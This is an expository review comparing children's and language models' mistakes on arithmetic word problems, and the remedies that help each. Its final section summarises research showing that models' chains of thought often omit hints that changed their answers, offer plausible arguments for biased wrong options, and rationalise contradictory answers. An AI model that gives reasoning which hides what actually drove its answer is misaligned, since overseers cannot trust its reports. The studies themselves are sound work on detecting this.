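Some researchers ask models to imitate pupils, often to find out how hard a test question is without trying it on a real class. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US-wide test that Muth's problems were modelled on. Ten models were told to answer as fourth, eighth or twelfth graders at four levels of skill, and each model simulated a class of 300 pupils.

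The simulated classes were fairly good at showing which questions real pupils found hard. When the researchers averaged the three best models, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.75 for fourth graders, 0.76 for eighth graders and 0.82 for twelfth graders. Asking a model directly what percentage of pupils would solve a question was almost useless, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.14.

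The simulated pupils were much worse at reproducing real pupils' mistakes. Their most common wrong option matched that of real pupils on only 31% to 47% of questions. Guessing among the wrong options would match on 33% of questions with four options and 25% of those with five, so the weakest models may have done no better than chance. Acquaye and colleagues give lower chance levels, 25% and 20%, but these include the correct option, which can't be the most common wrong one.

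Models that were better at mathematics were often worse at imitating pupils. Gemma 2 9B solved 72% of the questions and had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, while Qwen 2.5 32B solved 93% and had correlations of 0.51 to 0.62. A model that rarely gets a question wrong may have little basis for predicting which pupils will struggle with it.

Telling a model to act like a pupil does not reliably give it a pupil's ability. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, placed 11 models on the same ability scale as US pupils, using 489 questions from the same national test. When answering normally, strong models scored far above the average pupil. Telling them to answer like an average pupil in a given grade changed their scores, but no combination of model and instructions matched average pupils in every grade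 and both subjects.

Even a perfect match on that scale would show only that a model and a pupil get about as many questions right. Li and colleagues describe a study of reading questions in which telling models to perform worse lowered their accuracy but didn't reliably lead them to make learners' errors. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) uses the term "homogeneity gap" for the general problem that models simulating students are too accurate and make errors that don't follow the patterns of typical learners.

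Giving a model more information about a pupil's mistake helps only partly. *MalruleLib* (2026) turns misconceptions from 67 research papers into step-by-step procedures. One procedure is to borrow in subtraction without reducing the next digit. A pupil who does this calculates 408 − 384 as 124 instead of 24. If a shop has 561 items and sells 526, the same pupil will say 45 remain instead of 35.

The researchers tested whether nine models could predict a pupil's mistakes, not whether the models made the same mistakes. They gave the models examples of a pupil's work and asked what the pupil would answer next. Accuracy was 10 to 21 points lower when the new problem had a different format from the examples, and 3 to 15 points higher when the models saw the pupil's steps as well as the answers.

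The overview in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes many other projects that train models directly on pupils' errors. Such models may be useful for testing teaching software, but they don't help determine whether ordinary models fail like children, because their resemblance to children comes from that training.

### Does longer reasoning match longer thinking?

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought with how long people took to respond, in four areas of reasoning. The model wrote more where people took longer, both when comparing problems within a task and when comparing whole tasks.

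Longer problems take people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more, so length alone could explain a link between the two. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested this with questions about the best explanation for an observation. Question length correlated strongly with people's response times (r = 0.67). The amount that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote was still clearly related to those times after the researchers removed the effect of length.

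The match also doesn't seem to depend on how much a model reasons overall. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning setting of two GPT-OSS models didn't affect the match. Both models came from one family, and the researchers acknowledge that token count is a coarse measure of a model's computation.

These results are evidence that similar problems are demanding for people and reasoning models, but they don't show that both use the extra time in the same way. A problem with more steps will take almost any solver longer. On an inconsistent comparison, a child might reread a sentence, while a model might check a calculation. Response times could also fail to reveal the errors that matter most here, because a child who adds every number in the problem may answer quickly but incorrectly.

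A better test for word problems would compare response times on consistent and inconsistent versions, which have the same length. For distractors, researchers could compare a sentence containing an unneeded number with an equally long one containing none.

### Three explanations for a resemblance

Children and models both have trouble with misleading keywords. One possible explanation is that models learn to reproduce people's mistakes from their training text. Another is that children and models learn separately that keywords usually work. A third is that both solve the problems in a similar way, for example by trying to build a situation model and making mistakes when they have to reverse the relationship a sentence states.

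In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, Opedal and colleagues favour the influence of training text as an explanation. This influence could work in either of the first two ways, because a model can learn a misleading rule even from text that contains no errors. For example, Patel and colleagues trained a system only on correct calculations and gave it the words of each problem without their order. It still multiplied on seeing "every" when it should have divided.

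Children can learn such rules directly from a teacher or from standard problems, on which shortcuts often work, as Strohmaier and colleagues point out. The same answer can therefore come from the same rule learned in different ways.

The experiment suggested earlier would train small models on texts that differ only in how often keywords mislead. It could separate the explanations if every solution in the texts were correct, because the models would then have no human mistakes to copy. The first text would mostly pair "more" with addition, and the second would be balanced. The table shows whether each explanation predicts a consistency effect.

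| Explanation | "More" usually means addition | "More" means either equally often |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies human mistakes | No | No |
| The model learns that keywords usually work | Yes | No |
| The model has to turn the sentence around, as people may | Yes | Yes |

More than one explanation could be right. If the effect shrank with balanced text but did not disappear, learned keywords would be only part of the cause. The effect might also disappear after a model had enough practice in turning sentences around, so researchers would need to test for it throughout training.

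Researchers can't control every word problem children see, but they could have one class practise for several weeks on problems with balanced wording while another used an ordinary textbook. If the consistency effect shrank in the first class, this would support the keyword explanation. The evidence would be weaker than that from the experiment with models, because that class would also have had more practice with inconsistent sentences.

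Opedal and colleagues suggest looking for biases that children have and adults do not. Adults write most training text, so if a model shared such a bias, copying would not easily explain it. Hudson's question about how many more birds than worms there are, which kindergartners found very hard, could be a good first test. Copying would still be possible, though, because the training text may include textbooks for young children and research papers that describe their mistakes.

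### Why the same answer can come from different processes

Similar mistakes don't necessarily have a similar cause. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, compare the errors of five models with those of learners who apply a familiar rule where it doesn't belong. They had a model reword failed problems so that their grammar resembled that of solved problems. This raised the accuracy of a Llama model on GSM8K from 75% to 83%, and that of a weaker model, Granite, from 24% to 36%.

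The results suggest that wording caused some of the errors, but they do not show that the models were applying a rule in the wrong place. Simpler wording would also help a model that had misread a complicated sentence, just as it helps children. The figures may also exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers reworded only the failed problems and so could not count correct answers that rewording would have spoiled. They also tested no learners, so the comparison with people remains an analogy.

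Whether a model resembles human solvers can depend on what researchers measure. On Hegarty's eight pairs of problems, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct with step-by-step prompting solved all the consistent problems and five of the eight inconsistent ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Opedal and colleagues note that the less successful undergraduates in Hegarty's study had a similar gap, although their accuracy was quite different from the model's. With so few problems, the similarity could be due to chance.

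Children also have limits that models may not share. A child has to keep the story in mind while calculating, and the poor problem solvers Passolunghi studied had trouble keeping irrelevant details out of memory after hearing a problem once. A language model can use the whole text of the problem for each token it generates. If it adds an unneeded number, the cause isn't forgetting which numbers mattered, as it might be for a child.

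Models may still have comparable limits. Their accuracy falls as researchers add distractors, so they can have trouble using the right part of a text even when all of it is available. But the cause may be different in children, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. Researchers could check how much memory contributes to children's errors by reading some problems aloud once and leaving others in view. If children used far fewer unneeded numbers when they could see the text, part of their difficulty would come from having to remember the problem, which a model doesn't have to do in an ordinary test.

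Carrying shows why we shouldn't assume that models and people share every step of solving a word problem. Opedal and colleagues think models may do arithmetic differently because they lack the memory limits that make carrying hard for people. They think the similarities between models and people more likely come from training text, but consider it possible that both understand word problems and plan solutions in similar ways. Their accuracy tests can't distinguish between these two explanations.

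### The experiment that would help most

The most useful next step would be to give the same new problems to children and models and compare their wrong answers. The problems should cross misleading keywords with distractors, so that every story appears with consistent and inconsistent wording, and with no distractor, an unrelated one or a similar one. This makes six versions of each story. Take an inconsistent version with a similar distractor:

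"Mia has 23 marbles. She has 6 more marbles than Ben. Her sister has 4 marbles. How many marbles does Ben have?"

The correct answer is 17. A solver who adds because of the word "more" will answer 29, and one who adds every number will answer 33. A solver who understands the comparison but also uses the sister's marbles will answer 13 or 21. One who mistakes the sister's marbles for the difference will answer 19 or 27. These answers are all different, so a wrong answer can help show which strategy the solver used. In the version with an unrelated distractor, Mia's bag would have 4 pockets.

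Half the stories should require addition and half subtraction, since "fewer" may be harder to understand than "more" whatever the operation. The arithmetic should be easy enough that most errors come from choosing the wrong numbers or operation. If the researchers also vary the number of steps, they should keep the number of distractors the same. In part of the GSM-DC test by Yang and colleagues, the label "hard" meant at least five unneeded quantities in a two-step problem but could mean just two in a 16-step problem.

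*The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems* is a good model for testing the children. Hickendorff spread 48 problems over two booklets and used 16 versions of the test to vary which stories and numbers came with a distractor. No child in the new study should see two versions of the same story, because recognising the story could help the child solve the problem.

The researchers should then choose models that solve about as many of the plain problems as children in each grade. Strong models would solve nearly all of them and make too few errors to compare. The models should get the same instructions as the children and no answer options. Ideally, the researchers would also not tell the models to act like children, since the question is whether models make these errors without being told to.

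Each model should answer every problem many times, because its answers vary. The study would also need several different models, because a hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred children. Some pupils in a class may follow keywords while others add every number, so the researchers should look at individual children and models as well as averages.

For one child and one model, κ would be unreliable even with 48 problems, since its standard error would be about 0.14 at the accuracies used earlier. With several hundred children, the researchers could estimate how often children give each wrong answer to each problem and compare those rates with the models'. They could also compare one half of the children with the other half to see how much agreement to expect between solvers of the same kind.

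Third graders and models could each solve half the problems and still make different errors, for example if the children's wrong answers were mostly 29 and the models' were mostly 13. If both groups answered 29 on inconsistent problems but rarely used the sister's marbles, they would share a difficulty with comparisons but not with distractors. A shared strategy would become much more plausible if the same wrong answers were common in both groups and rose and fell together across all six versions. Researchers would still need to find out whether the children and models followed the keyword or misread the sentence, because either mistake leads to 29.

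## Do the remedies that help children also help models?

If children and models fail on word problems for the same reason, the same kind of help should work for both. Researchers have tried three similar kinds of help with each group: rewording the problem, having the solver set out how the quantities are related, and warning the solver about unneeded numbers or providing practice with them. Each has helped at least some children and some models. But the methods differ in detail, and most of the studies with children measured success on word problems in general, not on problems with irrelevant information.

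### Rewording the problem

More children solved De Corte's cookie problem when the wording made it clearer that Bob had some cookies at the start. In *Influence of situational and conceptual rewording on word problem solving*, Vicente, Orrantia and Verschaffel (2007) call this conceptual rewording because it makes explicit how the quantities are related. Situational rewording adds detail to the story, such as the characters' reasons for acting. The study compared the two kinds of rewording among 208 Spanish pupils in grades 3 to 5.

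In one problem, Peter had 37 metres of cable, bought some more, used some and ended up with 11 metres. The pupil has to find how much he bought. If he used 40 metres, he had 11 + 40 = 51 metres before that, so he bought 51 − 37 = 14 metres. The conceptual version adds that Peter joined the new cable to the old and used some of "the resulting total". The situational version explains that he is rewiring his house and doesn't have enough cable.

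The table gives the percentage of pupils' solutions with the right numbers and operations, ignoring slips in calculation.

| Grade | Standard wording | Conceptual rewording | Situational rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 50 | 17 |
| 4 | 31 | 51 | 35 |
| 5 | 33 | 44 | 33 |

Conceptual rewording clearly helped third and fourth graders, but the improvement among fifth graders was not statistically significant. The rewording made almost no difference on an easier version that asked how much cable Peter used, which pupils can solve by following the events in order. The richer story did not help with either version, and fourth graders did worse with it on the easier one (70% against 84%). Shorter additions to the story, tested in a second experiment, didn't improve results overall either.

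Adding to the story may help in other cases. *The Effect of Contextual and Conceptual Rewording on Mathematical Problem-Solving Performance* (2016) reports that rewording reduced errors among Iranian seventh graders, but each group had only 20 pupils.

The closest equivalent for models is an experiment by Williamson and colleagues, who reworded failed problems to resemble solved ones. This raised overall accuracy by 0.5 to 15.5 percentage points across five models and four collections of problems.

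The models might have solved some of the failed problems on a second attempt without any rewording, so the experiment needed a comparison group of problems that they retried with the original wording. The experiment also could not detect harm from rewording, whereas Vicente and colleagues could, because they gave every pupil all three wordings.

Williamson and colleagues also found that the GSM8K problems the models failed had more complex grammar. But their measure of complexity includes a count of all the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in a problem, which probably makes up most of the score, so the models may have failed these problems because they were longer. In one example, the original problem opens with Luke spending time at the beach, while the reworded version starts with his four-level sandcastle. The rewording removed the kind of background that had not helped the Spanish pupils.

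A fairer comparison would give models the three versions of the cable problem. If conceptual rewording helped them on the hard question but not the easy one, and the richer story didn't help on either, their similarity to the younger children would go beyond a general benefit from clearer wording.

### Setting out how the quantities are related

Schema-based teaching shows pupils how to recognise the structure of a problem and use it to choose a calculation. In one such programme, described by the Institute of Education Sciences, tutors taught three types of problem and had pupils transfer relevant and irrelevant information into graphs, charts and pictures. A diagram of the marble problem would have places for Mia's 12 marbles, the difference of 4 and Ben's unknown number, but none for the 3 pockets.

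Jitendra, Dupuis and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Impact of Schema-Based Instruction*, tested this approach with 109 third graders who had difficulties with mathematics. After 12 weeks of small-group tutoring, the pupils taught about structure did better on word problems than the control group, with an effect size of 0.46 (the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores). If scores follow a bell curve, this would put the average taught pupil ahead of about 68% of the control group.

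DAGGER, a method from Al Nazi and colleagues, has a language model do something similar. The model writes a graph instead of a chain of thought. The graph lists the quantities, labels each one as needed or as a distractor, and shows which quantities go into each calculation. For the marble problem, the model would label the 3 pockets as a distractor and define Ben's number as 12 − 4. A separate program then does the arithmetic, working back from the answer through only the quantities the answer depends on.

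The table gives the percentage of Bangla problems that Gemma 3 12B solved with each method.

| Method | MGSM, original | MGSM, distractors | MSVAMP, original | MSVAMP, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 |
| Graph, no extra training | 60.4 | 47.7 | 74.2 | 61.1 |
| Graph, after training | 78.4 | 64.0 | 78.8 | 66.8 |

After training, the graph method helped most on problems with distractors and did not lower accuracy on ordinary ones. But the method can help only if the model can write a correct graph. Without training, it lowered the model's accuracy on the original MGSM problems by 16 points. On the same problems, the smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 55% to 25%, and training only brought it back to 55%.

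The models improved without much practice on distractors. Their training problems had an average of 0.2 distractors each, compared with 2.7 in the test problems that had them. Labelling the distractors explains only part of the gain. On MSVAMP problems with distractors, the larger model solved 49% using a chain of thought without training, 60% when trained to write graphs without these labels, and 65% when trained to write graphs with them.

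Leaving the arithmetic to a computer is probably not the main reason either. GPT-4.1 got 50% of the MSVAMP problems with distractors right when it wrote ordinary computer programs to solve them, compared with 63% when it used a chain of thought and 65% when it used a graph. The benefit may come from having to state what each calculation depends on. That would fit the idea behind schema-based teaching, but Jitendra and colleagues' result concerns word problems in general, so it does not show that the children got better at ignoring unneeded numbers.

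Graphs and diagrams also share a weakness. The number of marbles Mia's sister has could seem to fit the place for Ben's marbles, but the number of pockets could not. Distractors like the sister's marbles remained the hardest for models that used DAGGER. The trials with children do not report whether diagrams help less with such distractors.

### Warnings and practice

Some lessons directly teach children to look for information they don't need. *Cognitive strategy interventions improve word problem solving and working memory in children* (Swanson, 2015) tested such lessons with 204 third graders, just under half of whom had difficulties with word problems. One group learned to underline the question, circle the numbers, draw a square around the keyword and cross out unneeded information before calculating. A second group learned to use diagrams, a third learned both methods, and a control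 group had only its normal lessons. Over 20 sessions, the number of irrelevant sentences in the practice problems for the first three groups rose from one to five.

The group that crossed out information did best on a standard test of story problems. After adjustment for earlier scores and reading, it averaged 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the diagram group and 0.32 for the control group and for the group that learned both methods. On this scale, 1 is the spread of scores before the lessons. All three taught groups had practised with irrelevant sentences, so such practice alone does not seem to have been enough.

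Children who had difficulties with word problems and relatively weak working memory did not benefit significantly from any of the lessons. Among children with weak working memory but no such difficulties, those who learned both methods scored well below the control group (0.19 against 0.75). The long list of steps may have overloaded them, though there were only 45 such children across all four groups. The test did not measure the effect of distractors separately, and drawing a square around the keyword could encourage the habit that leads to the answer 16 in the marble problem.

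The closest equivalent for models is the instruction to ignore irrelevant information, which modestly raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM-IC. Shi and colleagues also tried showing the model a worked example about Elsa's and Anna's apples, in which the solution leaves out Liz's 4 peaches. The example raised accuracy from 72% to 77%, almost as much as the instruction did, and the two together raised it to 78%. Neither remedy clearly hurt performance on ordinary problems, since accuracy fell from 60.3% to no lower than 58.8% on GSM8K and rose slightly on SVAMP.

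Giving the model four worked examples without distractors, rather than a single example, raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60% to 66%. But when the model also had the instruction, the four examples lowered accuracy on the longer GSM-IC problems from 76% to 71%. There is a similar concern that pupils learn from ordinary exercises to use every number. However, the four examples also had longer solutions than the single one, and they did not lower accuracy on two-step problems.

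A remedy that did not mention relevance worked better than any of these. Shi and colleagues had the model answer each problem 20 times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 72% to 88%. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 answers was right. So the model could reach the right answer to most problems despite the extra sentence, but not reliably. Researchers can't easily try this with children, who would remember the problem and might change their answer just because someone kept asking.

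### Training on problems with distractors

Developers can also train a model on distractor problems, as Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024) did in *Cutting Through the Noise* with three small models and a problem collection called ProbleMathic. Accuracy on other distractor problems was on average 7 points higher than after training on ordinary problems. Average accuracy on ordinary problems was about the same, but individual models differed widely. On ordinary problems with several steps, Mistral 7B scored 5 points lower and Llama 2 13B scored 8 points higher.

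Training on a mixture of ordinary and distractor problems raised scores by at most 2.4 points, much less than training on distractor problems alone, although the mixture included the same distractor problems. Models trained only on distractor problems did no worse on ordinary problems on average, so their larger gains probably didn't come from learning that there is always a number to leave out. The test sets were small, with only about 60 one-step distractor problems, so one more correct answer could raise a score by over 1.5 points.

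Yang and colleagues ran a larger experiment with GSM-DC, training copies of Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 problems each. The table shows the percentage of new problems, with up to 15 steps, on which the models got every step right.

| Distractors in training problems | Tested with distractors | Tested without distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 |
| Few | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| A medium number | 65.8 | 69.4 |
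| Many | 78.0 | 82.3 |
| Mixture of the three levels | 73.2 | 78.1 |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distractor problems without lowering accuracy on ordinary ones. Training with few distractors also helped, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary problems by 15 points, for reasons that aren't clear. Swanson's lessons gradually increased the number of irrelevant sentences from one to five, and the study did not test whether children would learn more by starting with five.

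The training helped much less on problems longer than those the model had practised on. On problems with distractors and 16 to 22 steps, the copy trained with many distractors solved 19%, compared with 13% for the copy trained with none.

### When is a shared remedy good evidence?

A remedy can work without acting on the cause of an error. Deleting the sentence about Mia's pockets would help any child or model that had used the 3. A child might have used it because of a classroom rule or because the number was hard to ignore, and a model might have used it because similar sentences in its training text came before a subtraction. Their improvement would not show that they had all made the mistake for the same reason.

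Different remedies can also raise the same scores. *Comprehension strategy instruction for Hispanic children with mathematical learning difficulties* reports effect sizes of 0.59 to 0.70 on three mathematics tests after comprehension lessons. Schema-based teaching helped too, so we can't tell from better scores alone whether a child's main difficulty was understanding the text or organising the quantities.

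Changes in particular wrong answers would be more informative. A solver who follows the keyword and uses every number answers 19 to the marble problem. Replacing the sentence with the equivalent one that uses "fewer" should change that answer to 5, and crossing out the pockets should change it to 16. If both remedies changed children's and models' answers in these ways, the similarity would go beyond a general improvement. Rewording could still help because it changes the keyword or because it makes the sentence easier to understand.

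Another open question is whether practice with one kind of distractor carries over to another. Shi and colleagues' worked example suggests it might. Its distractor was about Liz, who has no stated link to Elsa or Anna, but the example also raised accuracy from 68% to 74% when the distractor mentioned someone linked to a character.

The training experiments show less about this. GSM-DC's training and test distractors came from the same procedure. ProbleMathic's instructions for generating training problems ruled out distractors with the same unit as a number in the original problem, but some of its handwritten test problems had such distractors. In one, Victor's brownies and cookies both contain scoops of brown sugar, and only some of those amounts matter. This difference between training and test problems could have been a good test of transfer, but some training distractors broke the rule,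 and Anantheswaran and colleagues did not report separate results for each kind of distractor.

Researchers could give children and models the same practice with distractors like the pockets, then test them on problems where a sister's marbles are the distractor. A solver who had learned only to ignore numbers that don't count marbles would still wrongly include the sister's. The test should also include problems that require the sister's marbles, to catch solvers who have learned to discard too much. If the sister has 3 marbles and the question is how many the three children have altogether, the answer is 12 + 8 + 3 = 23, and a solver who leaves out the sister's marbles will answer 20.

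## Do explanations show how an answer was reached?

A wrong answer can rule out some causes of an error, but often more than one remains possible. A researcher can also ask the solver for an explanation. People report what they are thinking while they solve a problem more reliably than they report why they gave an answer. A model's chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but it often omits things that changed the answer.

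### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what they are attending to as they solve a problem. Someone multiplying 36 by 4 in their head might say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two". Saying this may slow the calculation but should not change the steps, because the numbers are already in short-term memory. Explaining why each step is right could change them, because the person has to think about things they would otherwise have ignored.

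Later experiments support this distinction. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud made almost no difference to people's performance, while describing or explaining their thoughts improved it. This is good evidence that thinking aloud does not disturb the task, but the reports may still be incomplete, since people cannot report steps they never attend to, such as how they remembered that four sixes are 24.

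Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson were more pessimistic in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review of studies in which people explained their own behaviour. In one study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

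Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the causes of their behaviour and instead give reasons that seem plausible. In several of the studies, people who had only heard a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as those who had been in it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The shoppers had to name a cause that they had probably never noticed, while someone who carries a two has to keep it in mind. A child who solves a word problem may therefore be able to report "I added 12 and 4" but not "I added because I saw the word 'more'". The second report would be more useful for identifying direct translation, but people are worse at giving that kind of report.

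### Children who used a shortcut before reporting it

In *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) tested how well children's reports matched the methods they used. They gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24 and asked them after each one how they had solved it. A child can add 24 and then subtract it, which takes these pupils a long time, or notice that the 24s cancel out.

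Many children started answering within about four seconds, too fast to have done both calculations, but said they had added and subtracted. Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported it. Siegler and Stern concluded that the children had discovered it unconsciously.

Alternatively, the children might have known about the shortcut but thought that the adult wanted to hear about proper calculations. The captain problem shows that pupils have such beliefs about what adults expect. Either way, the reports were wrong about the method, and the researchers could tell only because they had also timed the children.

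Instructions can also affect what people report. In *Telling Stories*, Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) asked adults how they solved simple arithmetic problems. Some instructions suggested that people usually remember the answers, and others suggested that people use methods such as counting. Participants' reports shifted towards the strategy their instructions suggested. The instructions may have changed how participants solved the problems or only what they reported. Either way, the reports are a poor guide to how participants would have solved the problems without those instructions.

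These findings matter for the interviews suggested earlier for children who use an unneeded number. Asking "What did you do?" straight after the problem is safer than asking "Why did you use that number?" at the end of a test. Even then, researchers should check the child's reply against their wrong answers on other problems or the time they took.

### What it means for a chain of thought to be faithful

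*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in calling reasoning faithful if it accurately represents the process behind a model's prediction.

An explanation can be faithful to how a model reached its answer even when the reasoning is wrong. If a model writes "12 + 4 = 16" for the marble problem and answers 16 because of that line, the explanation accurately shows its mistake. Another model might get 8 by some other route and then write a correct subtraction that played no part in the answer. A teacher would prefer the second model's work, but it shows less about how the model got its answer.

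Researchers cannot compare the text directly with a complete record of the model's reasoning, because no such record exists. Instead, they use indirect tests.

| Test | What researchers do | Evidence against faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Add a cue that points to one answer | The model switches to that answer without mentioning the cue |
| Truncation | Cut the written steps short and ask for the answer | The model already gives the answer it gave after all the steps |
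| Inserted error | Put a mistake into one step | The model gives the same answer as before |
| Internal activity | Trace the calculations inside the model | The model calculates in a different way from the one it describes |

Passing a test rules out only one way an explanation can be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about behaviour in general. Written steps must fit a model's answers to be faithful, but that fit doesn't prove that the model used those steps internally.

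### Adding a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tried to bias two early models towards particular options. In one test, the right option in every worked example was (A), and the models then chose (A) more often on new questions. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. When that answer was wrong and the prompt had no worked examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read mentioned what had influenced the model.

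Many later experiments also put a suggested answer in the prompt. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) used the sentence "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", among other cues. The researchers ask a question without the hint, then ask it again with a hint towards an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought gives the hint as a reason.

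The acknowledgment rate is based only on responses in which the model switches to the answer a hint suggests. If a model is given hints on 100 questions, switches to the suggested answer on 20 and mentions the hint in 5 of those, its acknowledgment rate is 25%. The other 80 responses don't show whether the model acknowledges a hint's influence, because the hint may have had no effect on them.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both are reasoning models, so writing out long reasoning did not ensure that a model would mention what had changed its answer.

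Other models have acknowledged hints more often. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, also with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of those that appealed to someone's opinion.

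Differences between studies are harder to interpret, because researchers disagree about what counts as an acknowledgment. Suppose a model writes "A professor suggests C, but let me work it out" and then chooses C. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* does not count this, because the model mentions the professor without giving the suggestion as its reason. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) would count it, because any reference to the professor meets its criteria.

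### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. No short text can describe everything that happens inside a model. A hint might also make a model consider different facts, which it writes down and uses. The written steps would then be part of how the hint changed the answer, even though they don't mention the hint.

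This is a good reason not to dismiss a whole chain of thought because it leaves out a hint. But the missing part may be the most important one for explaining why a solver made an error. A pupil who copies 16 from a neighbour and then writes "12 + 4 = 16" has written a correct sum, and may have used it to check the answer. But a teacher who sees only the sum would wrongly conclude that the pupil had misunderstood the comparison.

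Whether models mention a hint also depends on its form. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used a hint without mentioning it when it simply gave the answer, but were more likely to write it out when it was a complicated equation. The researchers suggest that complexity pushes models to reason explicitly. If so, the low rates at which models mention simple hints may not apply to information they still have to calculate with.

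### Contradictory answers without any hint

Because hints are artificial, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that make the same comparison in opposite directions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

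In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and its example response correctly placed India in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time its explanation was that "south of" makes little sense for places on different continents. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that something other than the written reasons influenced the answers.

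The researchers used strict criteria so that occasional mistakes would not count. Each model answered every question ten times. A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that kind of question. By these criteria, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

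These rates are far lower than those from the hint tests, but the hint-test rates cover only cases where the hint changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs, including the many where nothing biased the model towards a wrong answer. A rate of 0.04% therefore does not mean that a model's reasoning is 99.96% faithful.

The contradictions could also arise because a change in wording leads a model to recall different facts, and its explanation then accurately describes what it recalled. In about half of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, the only problem was inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for one film. But in about 18%, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, which differences in recall cannot explain. The researchers could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

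### Cutting the reasoning short and inserting errors

Researchers can also change the written steps to test whether they affect the answer. Suppose a model solves a simpler marble problem by writing "Mia has 4 more than Ben. So Ben has 4 fewer than Mia. 12 − 4 = 8." In the truncation test, researchers give the model none of these sentences, then one, two and all three, and ask for the answer each time. If the model answers 8 with no sentences, it did not need the written steps to reach that answer.

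In the inserted-error test, researchers might change the last line of the model's explanation to "12 − 4 = 9" and let the model continue. An answer of 9 would show that the model used the line. An answer of 8 is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the line or corrected the mistake.

Lanham and colleagues ran both tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for four of these sets. The last two columns show roughly how often, on average, the model's answer changed when the researchers altered the steps at different points.

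| Questions | Correct without steps | Correct with steps | Different answer after truncation | Different answer after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The effect was by far the largest on the algebra word problems, where having the full reasoning instead of none changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the easy science questions. On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

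Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the written steps helped for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Writing more tokens gives a model more computation, so they replaced the steps with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy. The wording might also have carried hidden information, so they had another model paraphrase the steps, and accuracy stayed about the same. For this model, the improvement seems to have come from the meaning of the steps.

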